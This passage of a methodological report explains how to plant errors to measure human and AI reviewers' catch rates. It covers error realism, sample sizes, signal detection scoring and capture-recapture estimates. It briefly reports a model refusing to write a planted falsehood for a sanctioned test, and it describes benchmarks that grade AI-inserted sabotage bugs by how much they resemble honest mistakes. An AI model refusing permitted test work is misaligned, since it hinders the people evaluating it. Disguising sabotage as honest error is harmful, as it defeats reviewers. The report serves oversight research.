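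Making the errors hard enough to detect took several more rounds, and Litvak created the subtler ones by deleting text. One deletion removed a statistical transformation needed for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome. In a third case, which none of the AI systems raised, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (the plan that researchers file before a study) and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the most flattering.

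Together, the systems' comments caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the best single system caught 71. Litvak had kept revising the errors to make them harder to catch, so neither figure shows what share of natural errors AI systems would find.

The mix of errors matters too. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories, but some kinds are surely more common than others in real papers, and nobody knows the proportions. Litvak also checked only a sample of the errors by hand and acknowledges that a few may be wrong. That is tolerable in a first benchmark, but an organisation that uses planted errors to judge its staff should check all of them.

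To grade difficulty, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,699 tasks that people had labelled by how long a repair would take (under 15 minutes, up to an hour, or longer). It predicted the right label for 75% of tasks it hadn't seen. It consistently rated bugs that a model had inserted on request as easy, and rated rewrites and reversed fixes as much harder. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* instead filtered out easy examples, discarding 1,838 of 7,589 because at least seven of nine models had repaired them perfectly.

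Both approaches grade how hard a bug is to repair, but a reviewer must first find the bug without being told that anything is wrong. Once someone points out that the school's function ignores the rule about scores above 100, the repair takes a minute, but a reviewer might never notice the omission. A better way to grade a planted error for human review is to give the work containing it to several people who won't take part in the real test, let them review it at normal speed and record how many find the error.

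Severity needs a grade separate from difficulty, because an error that is hard to find may do little harm. Every reviewer could miss a misspelled variable name in a comment with no consequences, but the school's missing rule could change the results it publishes without anyone noticing. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 pairs of scientific papers and planted errors, uses only errors that undermine a paper's key claims. *BuggyMLE* reports how much each bug, on its own, lowers the final test score. An organisation could grade severity by asking what would happen if the item went out unchanged, then plant mostly serious errors at several levels of difficulty.

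### Removing the signs of planting

AI models often reveal the errors they plant. Yang and colleagues noticed that a model tended to add a comment pointing out the bug it had inserted, unless told not to. Granger and colleagues instructed their model not to add comments or change the formatting.

*BuggyMLE* grades the realism of its bugs from 1 to 5. The least realistic are open sabotage with a made-up comment to justify it. Those in the middle use a genuine technique in the wrong place, such as shuffling the inputs but not their matching labels. The most realistic resemble honest mistakes a researcher might make, and the code still runs.

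A planted error can leave clues even after the organiser removes the comments. If the organiser deletes the school's rule about scores above 100 but leaves a list called `valid`, an alert reader will wonder what made it valid. A report may have a sentence that refers to a deleted table, or a revision history that shows who changed a number. Some of these clues are fair, because real mistakes leave contradictions too, but the organiser should remove any that a real mistake wouldn't leave.

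Clean items need the same treatment as flawed ones. If a model has rewritten every flawed function and no clean ones, reviewers may learn to recognise the model's style and stop looking for errors. Many rewritten functions pass all their tests, and the organiser can use these as clean items after a further check.

### How realistic the errors look

Pham and colleagues tested whether synthetic bugs look real by asking 11 people with Python experience to tell them from real ones. The pool held 200 real bugs from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and 200 made with the rewriting method. For each bug, participants saw the faulty code, the fix, the error log and a short description written by an AI model. They gave 377 answers and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

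The participants labelled most bugs of both kinds as real: 65% of the real ones and 55% of the synthetic ones. The ten-point gap suggests that they could see some difference, though not much. If every answer were independent, the plausible range for overall accuracy would be about 50% to 60%, but the true range is probably wider because each person gave about 34 answers.

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also reports 55% accuracy, but its comparison has a serious flaw. Experts with more than five years of Python experience judged whether each bug in a mix of 100 from the benchmark and 100 from an older collection had occurred naturally or been injected by an AI model. The plausible range for their accuracy was 48% to 62%, so the result was consistent with guessing. The paper concludes there is no evidence that experts can reliably tell its bugs from natural ones.

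However, the older collection was *DebugBench* (2024), which used GPT-4 to plant its bugs. The experts were therefore comparing two sets of AI-made bugs, and their failure to tell the sets apart doesn't show that either looks natural.

Chen and colleagues had three software engineers compare each synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and choose which they would be more likely to encounter at work, with the majority deciding. Synthetic bugs as convincing as real ones should win about half the time. Bugs from the best version of rewriting won 51.8% of comparisons, while bugs that a model had inserted directly did much worse. This supports rewriting over direct insertion, although three judges are a small panel.

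The model that had learned from reversed fixes did even better. Its bugs won 55.9% of comparisons, and those from a version that first described the bug in words won 61.2%. Those bugs seemed more typical of real work than actual bugs did. This is a reason for caution, because people may prefer a tidy example of a familiar mistake to the messier ones that occur in practice.

*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI-made errors can look realistic individually but, as a set, misrepresent what students get wrong. Annotators took 84% of 196 AI-made submissions for students' work and rated the AI-made errors as more plausible than real students' errors (4.27 compared with 3.78). But the AI-made errors were less varied than the students', with faulty conditions and mistakes at boundaries making up more than two-thirds of them.

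### Why looking real doesn't settle difficulty

A convincing planted error may still be much harder or easier to catch than a natural one. When Chen and colleagues had four AI models try to repair the bugs, the models fixed 70% to 97% of the real ones, but only 32% to 48% of those from the model trained on reversed fixes and 17% to 37% of those from the version that won most often on realism. The researchers planted the synthetic bugs in the same files as the real ones, so differences between files don't explain the gap.

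Sonwane and colleagues found similar results. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, fixed 64% of bugs from human-written changes, 55% of those that an agent had inserted on purpose and 41% of those that an agent had introduced by accident while building features. The accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types than the deliberate ones, but they came with far larger changes, touching about four files on average, so the model had more code to search.

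Some of the real bugs may have been easier to fix because the public fixes were in the models' training data. All these figures also measure repair by AI models that had already been alerted to a problem, so they don't show how many of the bugs a human reviewer would notice. Mechanical errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, AI reviewers missed mutants less often than real bugs in the same designs.

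## How many errors to plant and how to score the response

A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to over 90%. The organiser therefore has to decide before the test how many errors to plant, where to put them, and what counts as catching one.

### How little a few errors prove

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The same 75% result means more as the number of planted errors grows:

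| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 51% to 91% |
| 40 | 30 | 59% to 87% |
| 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% |
| 400 | 300 | 70% to 79% |

Halving the width of the interval around a detection rate takes about four times as many planted errors. Even a fairly large test leaves some doubt about the rate. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests automatic checkers on medical physics calculations, reports that one check detected 37% of 150 planted errors, with an interval from 30% to 46%.

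Managers often want to know whether the catch rate has changed, perhaps because the team has adopted a new AI system. This takes more errors, because the rates before and after are both uncertain. Suppose the true rate falls from 75% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power, in statistical terms), the number of errors needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

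The 1.96 allows at most a 5% risk of announcing a change that hasn't happened, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The organiser needs about 300 errors in total. With only 20 in each period, the chance of detecting the fall is about one in six. Detecting a smaller fall, from 75% to 70%, would take about 1,250 errors per period, which few organisations could manage.

These calculations treat every response as separate evidence. If 15 reviewers see the same ten errors, the organiser has 150 responses but only ten errors, and one unusually easy error can add 15 catches. It is better to plant many different errors and show each to a few reviewers.

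### What a dozen results say about one doctor

In the email drill that Hunter and colleagues describe, the AI adds false medical information to about one draft in a thousand. A doctor who sees 50 drafts a day for 240 working days a year would see 12,000 drafts and about 12 planted errors. If the doctor caught nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the doctor's catch rate would run from 43% to 95%. Collecting 150 results would take more than 12 years, and by then the AI system would have changed many times.

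A manager who ranked doctors on a dozen planted errors each, then praised the best and sent the worst for retraining, would mostly be responding to chance. Suppose a hospital has 30 doctors who all catch 75% of such errors in the long run. In a typical year, about one of them would catch all 12, and one or two would catch six or fewer.

The 30 doctors together would see about 360 planted errors a year. If they caught 270, the interval for the team's catch rate would be about 70% to 79%. Five months of results before a change and five months after would be enough to detect a fall from 75% to 60%. The hospital could estimate the team's catch rate and tell whether it had dropped a lot. It couldn't tell which doctors read carefully, and the team average could be good even if one doctor read nothing.

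The best evidence on how many planted errors it takes to score one person reliably comes from airport screening. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million responses to planted threat images from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores due to real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average.

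Buser and colleagues regard 0.7 as enough for a first indication or for judging a group. Before a result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they advise at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their data followed a standard formula for how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 170 to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If doctors' scores behaved like screeners', a dozen planted errors would give a reliability of only about 0.2. Airport screeners' scores can reach 0.8 or 0.9 because screeners look at a great many bags and the system puts a threat image into 2.9% of them, 29 times the rate in the email drill.

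Data labelling companies also use much higher rates. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of questions with known answers should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 12,000 drafts, that would mean about 110 planted errors a year. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) suggests using a few tens to a hundred such questions. But an employer can't simply copy these numbers into live medical work, because a labelling question takes seconds to answer and a wrong answer does no harm.

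Specialist work may never provide enough planted errors to judge one person's checking. The Houston forensic laboratory's firearms section receives about one mock case a month. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 cases in five and a half years for 11 examiners, or fewer than five each, although most cases involved several comparisons. If an organisation has to judge an individual, it should hold a separate session in a test environment, with a hundred or more errors spread over several days.

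### Where to put the errors

The organiser should randomly select which items receive an error. An organiser who picks items by hand will tend to choose those that are easy to alter, or to plant errors at the same quiet hour each week, and the catch rate will then apply only to those items or that hour.

A simple method is to divide the eligible items into groups by time of day and type of work, then draw at random within each group. The organiser should also spread errors of each difficulty across the groups, so that a tired team doesn't get a batch of hard errors by chance. People outside the test should grade the difficulty beforehand. With three levels of difficulty and four parts of the working day, 60 errors would put five in each combination. But five errors are far too few to show that people miss more late in the afternoon. Testing for that requires enough errors for a proper comparison,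 as in the calculation above.

If a team is tested before and after a change and the second set of errors is harder, the team will seem to have got worse. The organiser can avoid this by splitting one pool of errors at random into two sets. Half the reviewers get the first set before the change and the second set after it, and the other half get the sets in the opposite order.

Difficulty should vary because a test that everyone passes can't reveal a decline. The Houston laboratory deliberately includes some hard comparisons. For example, it has used bullets from Glock pistols, whose barrels leave poor markings.

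Safety rules can also limit what a result covers. If managers don't run drills during emergencies, or doctors suspend them, the catch rate comes only from calmer periods and probably overstates what people catch in a crisis.

Clean items should come from the same queue, at the same hours and through the same software as the flawed ones, and they shouldn't all be obviously fine. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a person who rejects anything unusual loses marks.

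When natural errors are rare, the test needs many clean items. If a reviewer raises no false alarms on 150 clean items, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. In work where only 1% of items are flawed, that rate would produce more false alarms than there are errors. *MedPhysBench* applied its measured rates to such a case and found that, for seven of the AI models it tested, at most 9% of the alarms would be for real errors. In live review, the organiser can get clean items with little effort by drawing a random sample of unaltered work and having an expert check it.

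### When reviewers recognise the errors or warn each other

Suppose reviewers would normally catch half of 100 planted errors, but 20 of the errors carry some sign that they were planted. The reviewers will catch those 20 and half of the other 80, so their skill at spotting tests will raise the measured rate from 50% to 60%.

People who know their work well can recognise a planted case from small signs. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Houston analysts recognised 51 of 901 completed mock cases. Some submission forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it, and several blood samples had consecutive case numbers. The drugs section accounted for 31 of the 51. Two analysts there who worked near each other received samples of the same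 substance and noticed that their readings were almost identical. Supervisors then began giving similar cases to analysts who didn't sit together.

The laboratory gives a gift card to any analyst who correctly identifies a mock case and explains how, and charges a dollar to any analyst who mistakes a real case for a mock one. The quality team uses the explanations to make better mock cases. Wrong guesses matter too, because some correct guesses are lucky. One examiner identified a mock case because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts unusually aware of the programme, so an organiser who copies it may get more natural-looking errors but make reviewers behave less naturally.

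Asking a model to write a planted error can expose the error. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a test candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now use ordinary code to insert the error after the model has replied.

A single message can ruin a test. In April 2006 an official at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) emailed staff a "Notice of Possible Security Test". A manager who asked to forward the warning said he had thought it concerned unauthorised testing by outsiders, according to *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), a report by the homeland security department's inspector general (DHS OIG). The inspector general nevertheless concluded that the email had alerted screeners to a covert test, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal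 e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009).

Outsiders can check for such problems by repeating some of the tests. In *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office compared detection rates from the same covert tests run by airport staff and by headquarters staff. It concluded that the TSA could not assure the quality of the tests that airports ran. The rates are classified. A gap between local and outside testers' results could have causes other than tip-offs, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

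The organiser can also check the order of responses, because if the first few people to receive an error usually miss it and later ones usually catch it, they have probably been talking to each other. The simplest defence is to give colleagues different errors and never reuse one.

### Deciding what counts as a catch

Suppose an AI draft tells a patient to take a tablet twice a day when the doctor prescribed it once a day. The organiser could record four different things:

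- *Noticed:* the doctor stops the draft or marks it as doubtful.
- *Noticed for the right reason:* the doctor identifies the dose as the problem.
- *Corrected:* the final email tells the patient to take one tablet a day.
- *Reported:* the doctor tells someone that the AI got the dose wrong.

A doctor can earn any one of these without the others. A doctor who rejects the draft because it sounds rude hasn't noticed the wrong dose, and one who rewrites every email from scratch may correct the dose without ever seeing the mistake. A doctor who fixes the dose without telling anyone has protected the patient, but nobody else learns that the AI makes such errors.

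Hunter and colleagues use two of these scores in their email example without distinguishing them. In one place, the system flags a doctor who tries to send the faulty email. In another, a doctor who fails to report the error receives a warning. A doctor who corrects the dose without reporting the error passes the first test and fails the second. An organiser should record all four scores where possible and choose the main one according to the purpose of the test. Correction matters most for the patient's safety, but noticing the error for the right reason is better evidence that the doctor read the draft critically.

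To learn why a reviewer rejected an item, the organiser has to ask after every rejection. If the question appeared only after planted errors, reviewers would soon work out which errors were planted.

The organiser also has to decide in advance how to score "I'm not sure". In their mock cases, Houston's firearms examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in about two-fifths of the comparisons. They gave that answer for 31% of true matches and 74% of true non-matches. The laboratory accepts it when the marks are too poor to support a firm answer, which is reasonable because it had included poor evidence on purpose. If it had counted every inconclusive answer as a miss, the examiners would have seemed to fail most of the non-matches.

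### Separating skill from suspicion

Reviewers can raise their catch rate by flagging more items, so a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", as Peh and colleagues put it. Airport systems that project a threat into the image of a passenger's bag usually have this weakness, because they record only whether the screener found the planted threat. Systems that show complete images of bags, some with a threat and some without, can also record false alarms.

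Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones separately from their readiness to flag items. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. Flawed items seem more wrong on average, but the impressions overlap because some errors look harmless and some sound work looks odd. The reviewer flags everything above a certain level of doubt.

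Sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound items, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has a d′ of zero. Response bias describes where the reviewer sets the level of doubt that triggers a flag. Both come from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

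Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −1.28 and 90% becomes +1.28. A positive bias means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative bias means they flag readily.

A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors but also flags 60% of clean items has a d′ of about 1.0 and a bias of −0.8. A colleague who catches only 50% but flags 2% of clean items has a d′ of about 2.1 and a bias of +1.0. The colleague is much better at telling good work from bad, although the catch rate alone would rank them far behind. Training might help the first reviewer, while the second may just need to be told to flag items when they are less certain.

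In small tests, a reviewer often catches every error or raises no false alarms, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The organiser does the same for false alarms.

The right amount of suspicion depends on the work. In the formula that Peh and colleagues give, a reviewer should flag an item when what they see is at least this many times as likely in flawed work as in sound work:

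(sound items ÷ flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Each cost includes the lost benefit of a correct decision. If one draft in 100 is flawed and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the result is 99 ÷ 20, or about five. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the result falls to about 0.1, and the reviewer should flag a draft even when its features are more typical of sound work than of flawed work.

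A reviewer's bias can shift unintentionally. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) had about 200 people review face matches proposed by each of four commercial algorithms. They accepted true matches at similar rates for all four, but they were quicker to accept the pairs selected by one of the algorithms, including false matches. Anyone who measured only true matches would have concluded that the choice of algorithm made no difference.

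False-alarm figures also need a clear denominator. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* divides a system's false flags on clean papers by all its flags on those papers, not by the number of papers. With a more structured prompt for machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's false flags fell from 12 to nine, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from 9% to 13% even though authors would have received fewer false complaints. This rate can't be used in the d′ formula, which needs the share of clean items flagged.

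### Twelve experts and 26 wrong scores

In an experiment that included most of these measurements, Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The system scores each video from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's work. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

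The researchers replaced 34 of the AI's 120 scores with ones at least two points away. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They later excluded eight of the 34, because the experts' own scores gave no clear answer or because finding the error took knowledge that the video didn't supply. That left 26, of which 17 were too harsh and nine too generous. An organiser who loses errors at the same rate would have to plant about 200 errors to end up with 150. The exclusions were reasonable, but they probably raised the catch rate by removing some of the hardest errors.

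The researchers counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of 80 unaltered scores that were close to the reference answer. This gives:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

The bias is about +0.7, so the experts were reluctant to reject the AI's scores. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also rejected 29% of the sound scores.

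The paper itself reports an AUC of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC uses the whole rating scale, so it doesn't depend on counting only ratings of 1 and 2 as catches. Under the usual assumptions, a d′ of 1.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79, which is close to the reported 0.77.

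Both figures depend on the mix of errors planted, because the experts caught some kinds much more often than others. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If the false-alarm rate is the same for each size of error, d′ rises from about 0.7 for two-point errors to about 1.4 for four-point errors. The experts also caught 51% of the scores that were too generous but 40% of those that were too harsh.

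Pooling can hide differences between experts as well. Two reviewers could each have a d′ of 2 even if one is cautious and catches 50% of errors with 2% false alarms, while the other is suspicious and catches 98% with 50% false alarms. Their combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of 1.3. The organiser should therefore calculate d′ for each person who has enough results, then average the scores. With 26 errors per expert, *EduPanel* is too small to rank its experts, but it could show whether their readiness to reject varied widely.

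The 44% is also less certain than it seems. Twelve experts responding to 26 errors gave 312 responses, and if these were all independent, the interval would be about 38% to 50%. If all 12 experts had reacted identically to each error, there would be only 26 independent results, and the interval would be about 25% to 63%. The right width is somewhere between the two. Dong and colleagues allow for dependence between responses when they calculate the interval for the AUC (0.74 to 0.80) by resampling whole videos, though they acknowledge that 12 videos are few for this method.

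Some of the false alarms may have been fair objections. One researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, set the reference scores, and the experts had agreed only moderately when they scored alone. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so a planted "error" in judging it is less certainly an error than a wrong dose is.

The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had given their own scores before they saw the AI's. If an expert gave a video a 4 and then saw a planted 1, the right response was to reject the 1 and keep the 4. A revision could even have been a mistake, and 17% of the revisions made after planted errors moved towards the false score.

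The experiment therefore measured fairly well whether the experts noticed errors, but it couldn't measure whether they would correct them. To measure correction, the researchers could have entered the AI's score into the final record by default and asked the experts to change it when it was wrong. Most people who review AI-generated work are in that position, since the draft goes out as it is unless they intervene.

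## Estimating how many errors remain after review

Once an organisation knows what share of planted errors its reviewers catch, it can estimate how many natural errors they missed. It can also estimate this without planting errors, by comparing what several people found in the same work. Both calculations are short, but they can give estimates that are far too low.

### Working from planted errors

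Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace Mills's planting method to a 1972 IBM report. Suppose an organiser plants S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural ones. If planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, reviewers should find about the same share of each:

n / N ≈ s / S, so N ≈ n × S / s

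Here N is the number of natural errors in the work before the review.

McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, gives an example with an invented product. The company plants 50 errors, and its testers find 31 of them and 600 natural ones. The estimate is 600 × 50 / 31, or about 967 natural errors in total, so about 367 are still in the program.

The formula rests on a model of drawing without replacement, which statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. Imagine all S + N errors as balls in an urn, with the planted ones painted red. The testers draw s + n balls, and every ball is equally likely to be among them. The probability that exactly s of those balls are red is:

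C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(S + N, s + n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. N is the only unknown in this expression, and the observed result is most probable when N is n × S / s, rounded down. For McConnell's figures, that is 967.

Other values of N could also have produced the result. In 1981 Duran and Wiorkowski showed how to get correct confidence limits for Mills's method by ruling out any N that would make the result too unlikely. If there were 2,000 natural errors, the testers would have found about a third of all errors, and they would have been very unlikely to find as many as 31 of the 50 planted ones. If there were only 650, they would have been very unlikely to find as few as 31. At the 95% level, this leaves values of N from about 790 to 1,280, so between 190 and 680 errors remain. The 600 natural errors barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty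 comes from having only 50 planted ones.

The limits account for chance but not for poorly chosen planted errors. McConnell advises spreading the errors across everything the product does and including both crashes and cosmetic faults. McConnell also advises making each error by adding one or two lines of code, which are easy to delete safely later. This rule excludes errors made by leaving something out, so the company would learn little from the estimate about missing requirements.

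Planting too many errors in one place can also distort the estimate. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested AI models on files with different numbers of security flaws. One model found 91% of the flaws in C files that had a single flaw but only 44% in files that had five. An organiser who planted five flaws per file and applied the 44% detection rate to ordinary files could estimate about twice as many natural errors as there were. Planting one or two errors per item and using more items is safer.

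### Working from the overlap between two reviewers

Briand and colleagues credit Basin with a 1973 version that needs no planted errors. Two people test the same program separately, and the errors one finds take the place of planted ones.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a report and reviewer B finds 15, with ten in common. B found ten of A's 20 errors, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. Since B found 15, there should be about 30 in all. The two reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The same result comes from filling in the empty corner of a table:

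| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 10 | 10 |
| A missed it | 5 | ? |

If A's success with an error tells us nothing about B's, the two rows should have the same proportions. A's row is split evenly, so the missing number is five. In general, if A finds a errors, B finds b, and m of them are the same:

total ≈ a × b / m

This is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many animals in the next catch are marked.

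The simple formula is unreliable when the numbers are small, and it fails if the reviewers have no errors in common. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and takes one away at the end:

(a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5

The usual margin of error for this estimate is about seven errors either way, which puts the total between the 25 already found and about 36.

Chapman's formula always produces a number, even when the reviews contain no information about how many errors remain. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, applies it to a case where the tool that built a document found none of its errors and a separate auditing tool found 12. The formula estimates 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12 errors in total, which would mean none remain. But when one reviewer finds nothing, the formula always returns the other reviewer's count, so the estimate would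 be 12 whether the auditor caught every error or one in ten.

Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same error. If two reviewers describe one error in different words, the organiser may count it twice, which inflates the estimate. If the organiser missed three of the ten matches between A and B, the estimate would rise from 30 to 43. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples have a similar problem when they misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that these "ghosts" never turn up again, so they make the population seem larger than it is. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone has to confirm each finding before counting it.

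### Letting reviewers and errors differ

Ecologists have developed a family of models for animals that vary in how easy they are to catch. Applied to review, model M0 assumes that all reviewers are equally skilled and all errors equally hard to find. Mt lets reviewers differ in skill, Mh lets errors differ in difficulty, and Mth lets both vary. The two-reviewer formula belongs to Mt, so it still works if A is much better than B, but it goes wrong if some errors are much harder to find than others.

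Even the Mth model assumes that a better reviewer is better at finding every kind of error, which isn't true of a team in which one person checks the statistics and another checks the references. Such specialists find few of the same errors, so the formulas tend to overestimate the total number of errors.

Two estimators for Mh use the number of reviewers who found each error. Suppose k reviewers find D different errors between them, of which f₁ were found by exactly one reviewer and f₂ by exactly two. The jackknife estimator asks how many errors the team would lose if one reviewer had stayed at home. On average it would lose f₁ / k, since the errors that nobody else found would disappear with the reviewer who found them. The simplest version uses that loss to estimate how many errors are still missing:

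total ≈ D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

Chao's estimator compares the errors that one reviewer found with those that two found:

total ≈ D + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If four reviewers find 30 different errors, 12 of them once and six of them twice, the jackknife estimates a total of 39 errors and Chao's estimator gives 42. If only one error had turned up exactly twice, and the other five three times, the jackknife would still give 39 but Chao's estimator would give 102. Chao's estimator can't give an answer when no error turns up exactly twice.

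### Twenty easy errors and twenty hard ones

Suppose a report contains 40 errors. Each reviewer catches 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones, and they work entirely separately. On average, each finds 18 easy errors and two hard ones. They will usually both find the same easy errors but almost never the same hard one, so they have about 16.4 errors in common. The estimate is:

20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24

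The two reviewers have found 23.6 different errors between them. About 16 errors remain, nearly all of them hard to find, although the report seems almost clean.

The reviewers' results are linked even though they didn't talk to each other. If A found an error, it was probably easy, so B probably found it too. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) expresses this link as an odds ratio, which is the number of errors both reviewers found times the number neither found, divided by the product of the numbers that only A and only B found. The standard formula assumes that this ratio is one, but here it is 16.4 × 16.4 / (3.6 × 3.6), or about 21. An organiser can't check the ratio from the reviews, because it depends on the number of errors that neither reviewer found.

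Planting errors doesn't help if they are all easy to catch. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 of the 40 natural errors in a piece of work that also contains 20 planted ones. If the planted errors are all easy, the reviewer catches 18 of them, and the estimated number of natural errors is 20 × 20 / 18, or about 22. If they are all hard, the reviewer catches two and the estimate is 200. With ten of each, the reviewer catches ten and the estimate is 40, which is correct.

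An organiser can use planted errors to estimate how many errors remain, but only if they know the mix of natural errors or make a separate estimate for each kind. Separate estimates require planting many hard errors. If the organiser plants 20 and the reviewer catches 10% of hard errors, the reviewer has a 12% chance of missing all 20, which leaves no estimate for that kind.

McConnell suggests that organisations can be more confident when different methods agree. In the GigaTron example, the planted errors give an estimated total of 967 errors. Splitting the testers' findings into two pools of 400 and 350, with 150 in common, gives 933. But estimates of 24 and 22 agree just as well, and both are far below the true number of 40 because both methods missed the hard errors for the same reason.

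More reviewers improve the estimates. With four, the average results would give about 31 by the jackknife and 36 by Chao's estimator, which is still too low but much closer to the true number. Two reviewers provide too little information for the formulas to distinguish an error that is hard to find from one that a reviewer happened to miss.

### How the estimates compare with known totals

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in the early 1990s. Nobody knew how many errors the designs contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did, but inspectors who had missed the hard errors would have trouble noticing that an estimate left them out.

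Briand and colleagues used results from two experiments in which software professionals at NASA had read four requirements documents, with six to eight people reading each version. The documents contained between 15 and 29 known errors, which people had originally made by accident and the experimenters had put back. Briand and colleagues combined the individual results into every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimated number of errors with the true number.

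Most estimates were too low. For three of the estimators, including the jackknife, the median estimate was 36% to 52% below the true number of errors with two inspectors and 28% to 34% below it with three. With four or more, the models that allow some errors to be harder to find than others were off by a median of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues therefore advise using at least four inspectors and the jackknife. Chao's estimator was about as accurate on average but occasionally gave enormous overestimates.

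Accounting for differences in inspectors' skill had little effect, perhaps because the NASA inspectors were all experienced. A team with a senior engineer, a trainee and an AI system would vary much more in skill, so this result may not apply to it.

Briand and colleagues tried to correct the bias by scaling up new estimates according to how far past ones had fallen short, but this failed. Multiplying an estimate also multiplies its random error, and the bias differed between documents. The correction was too small where the original estimate had been far too low, and it produced overestimates where the original had been nearly right.

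In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) had more success with a correction that sorts errors into groups before estimating. They had people look for 38 spelling and grammar mistakes planted in a text. Briand and colleagues report that separating the mistakes found by more than 40% of readers from the rest improved the estimate, though it was still too low. When the mistakes found by only one reader were given their own group, the estimate was too high.

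Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, objects that capture-recapture gives no warning when an estimate is badly wrong. Padberg's alternative compares a new inspection with earlier ones whose total defect counts the organisation later learned, and gives a range with a level of confidence. On half of the NASA inspections, its average error was 6.6%. On the other half, confidence was low and Padberg discarded the estimates. Identifying unreliable estimates this way is sensible, but the study covered only 16 inspections, and few teams that review AI-written work have comparable records of past inspections.

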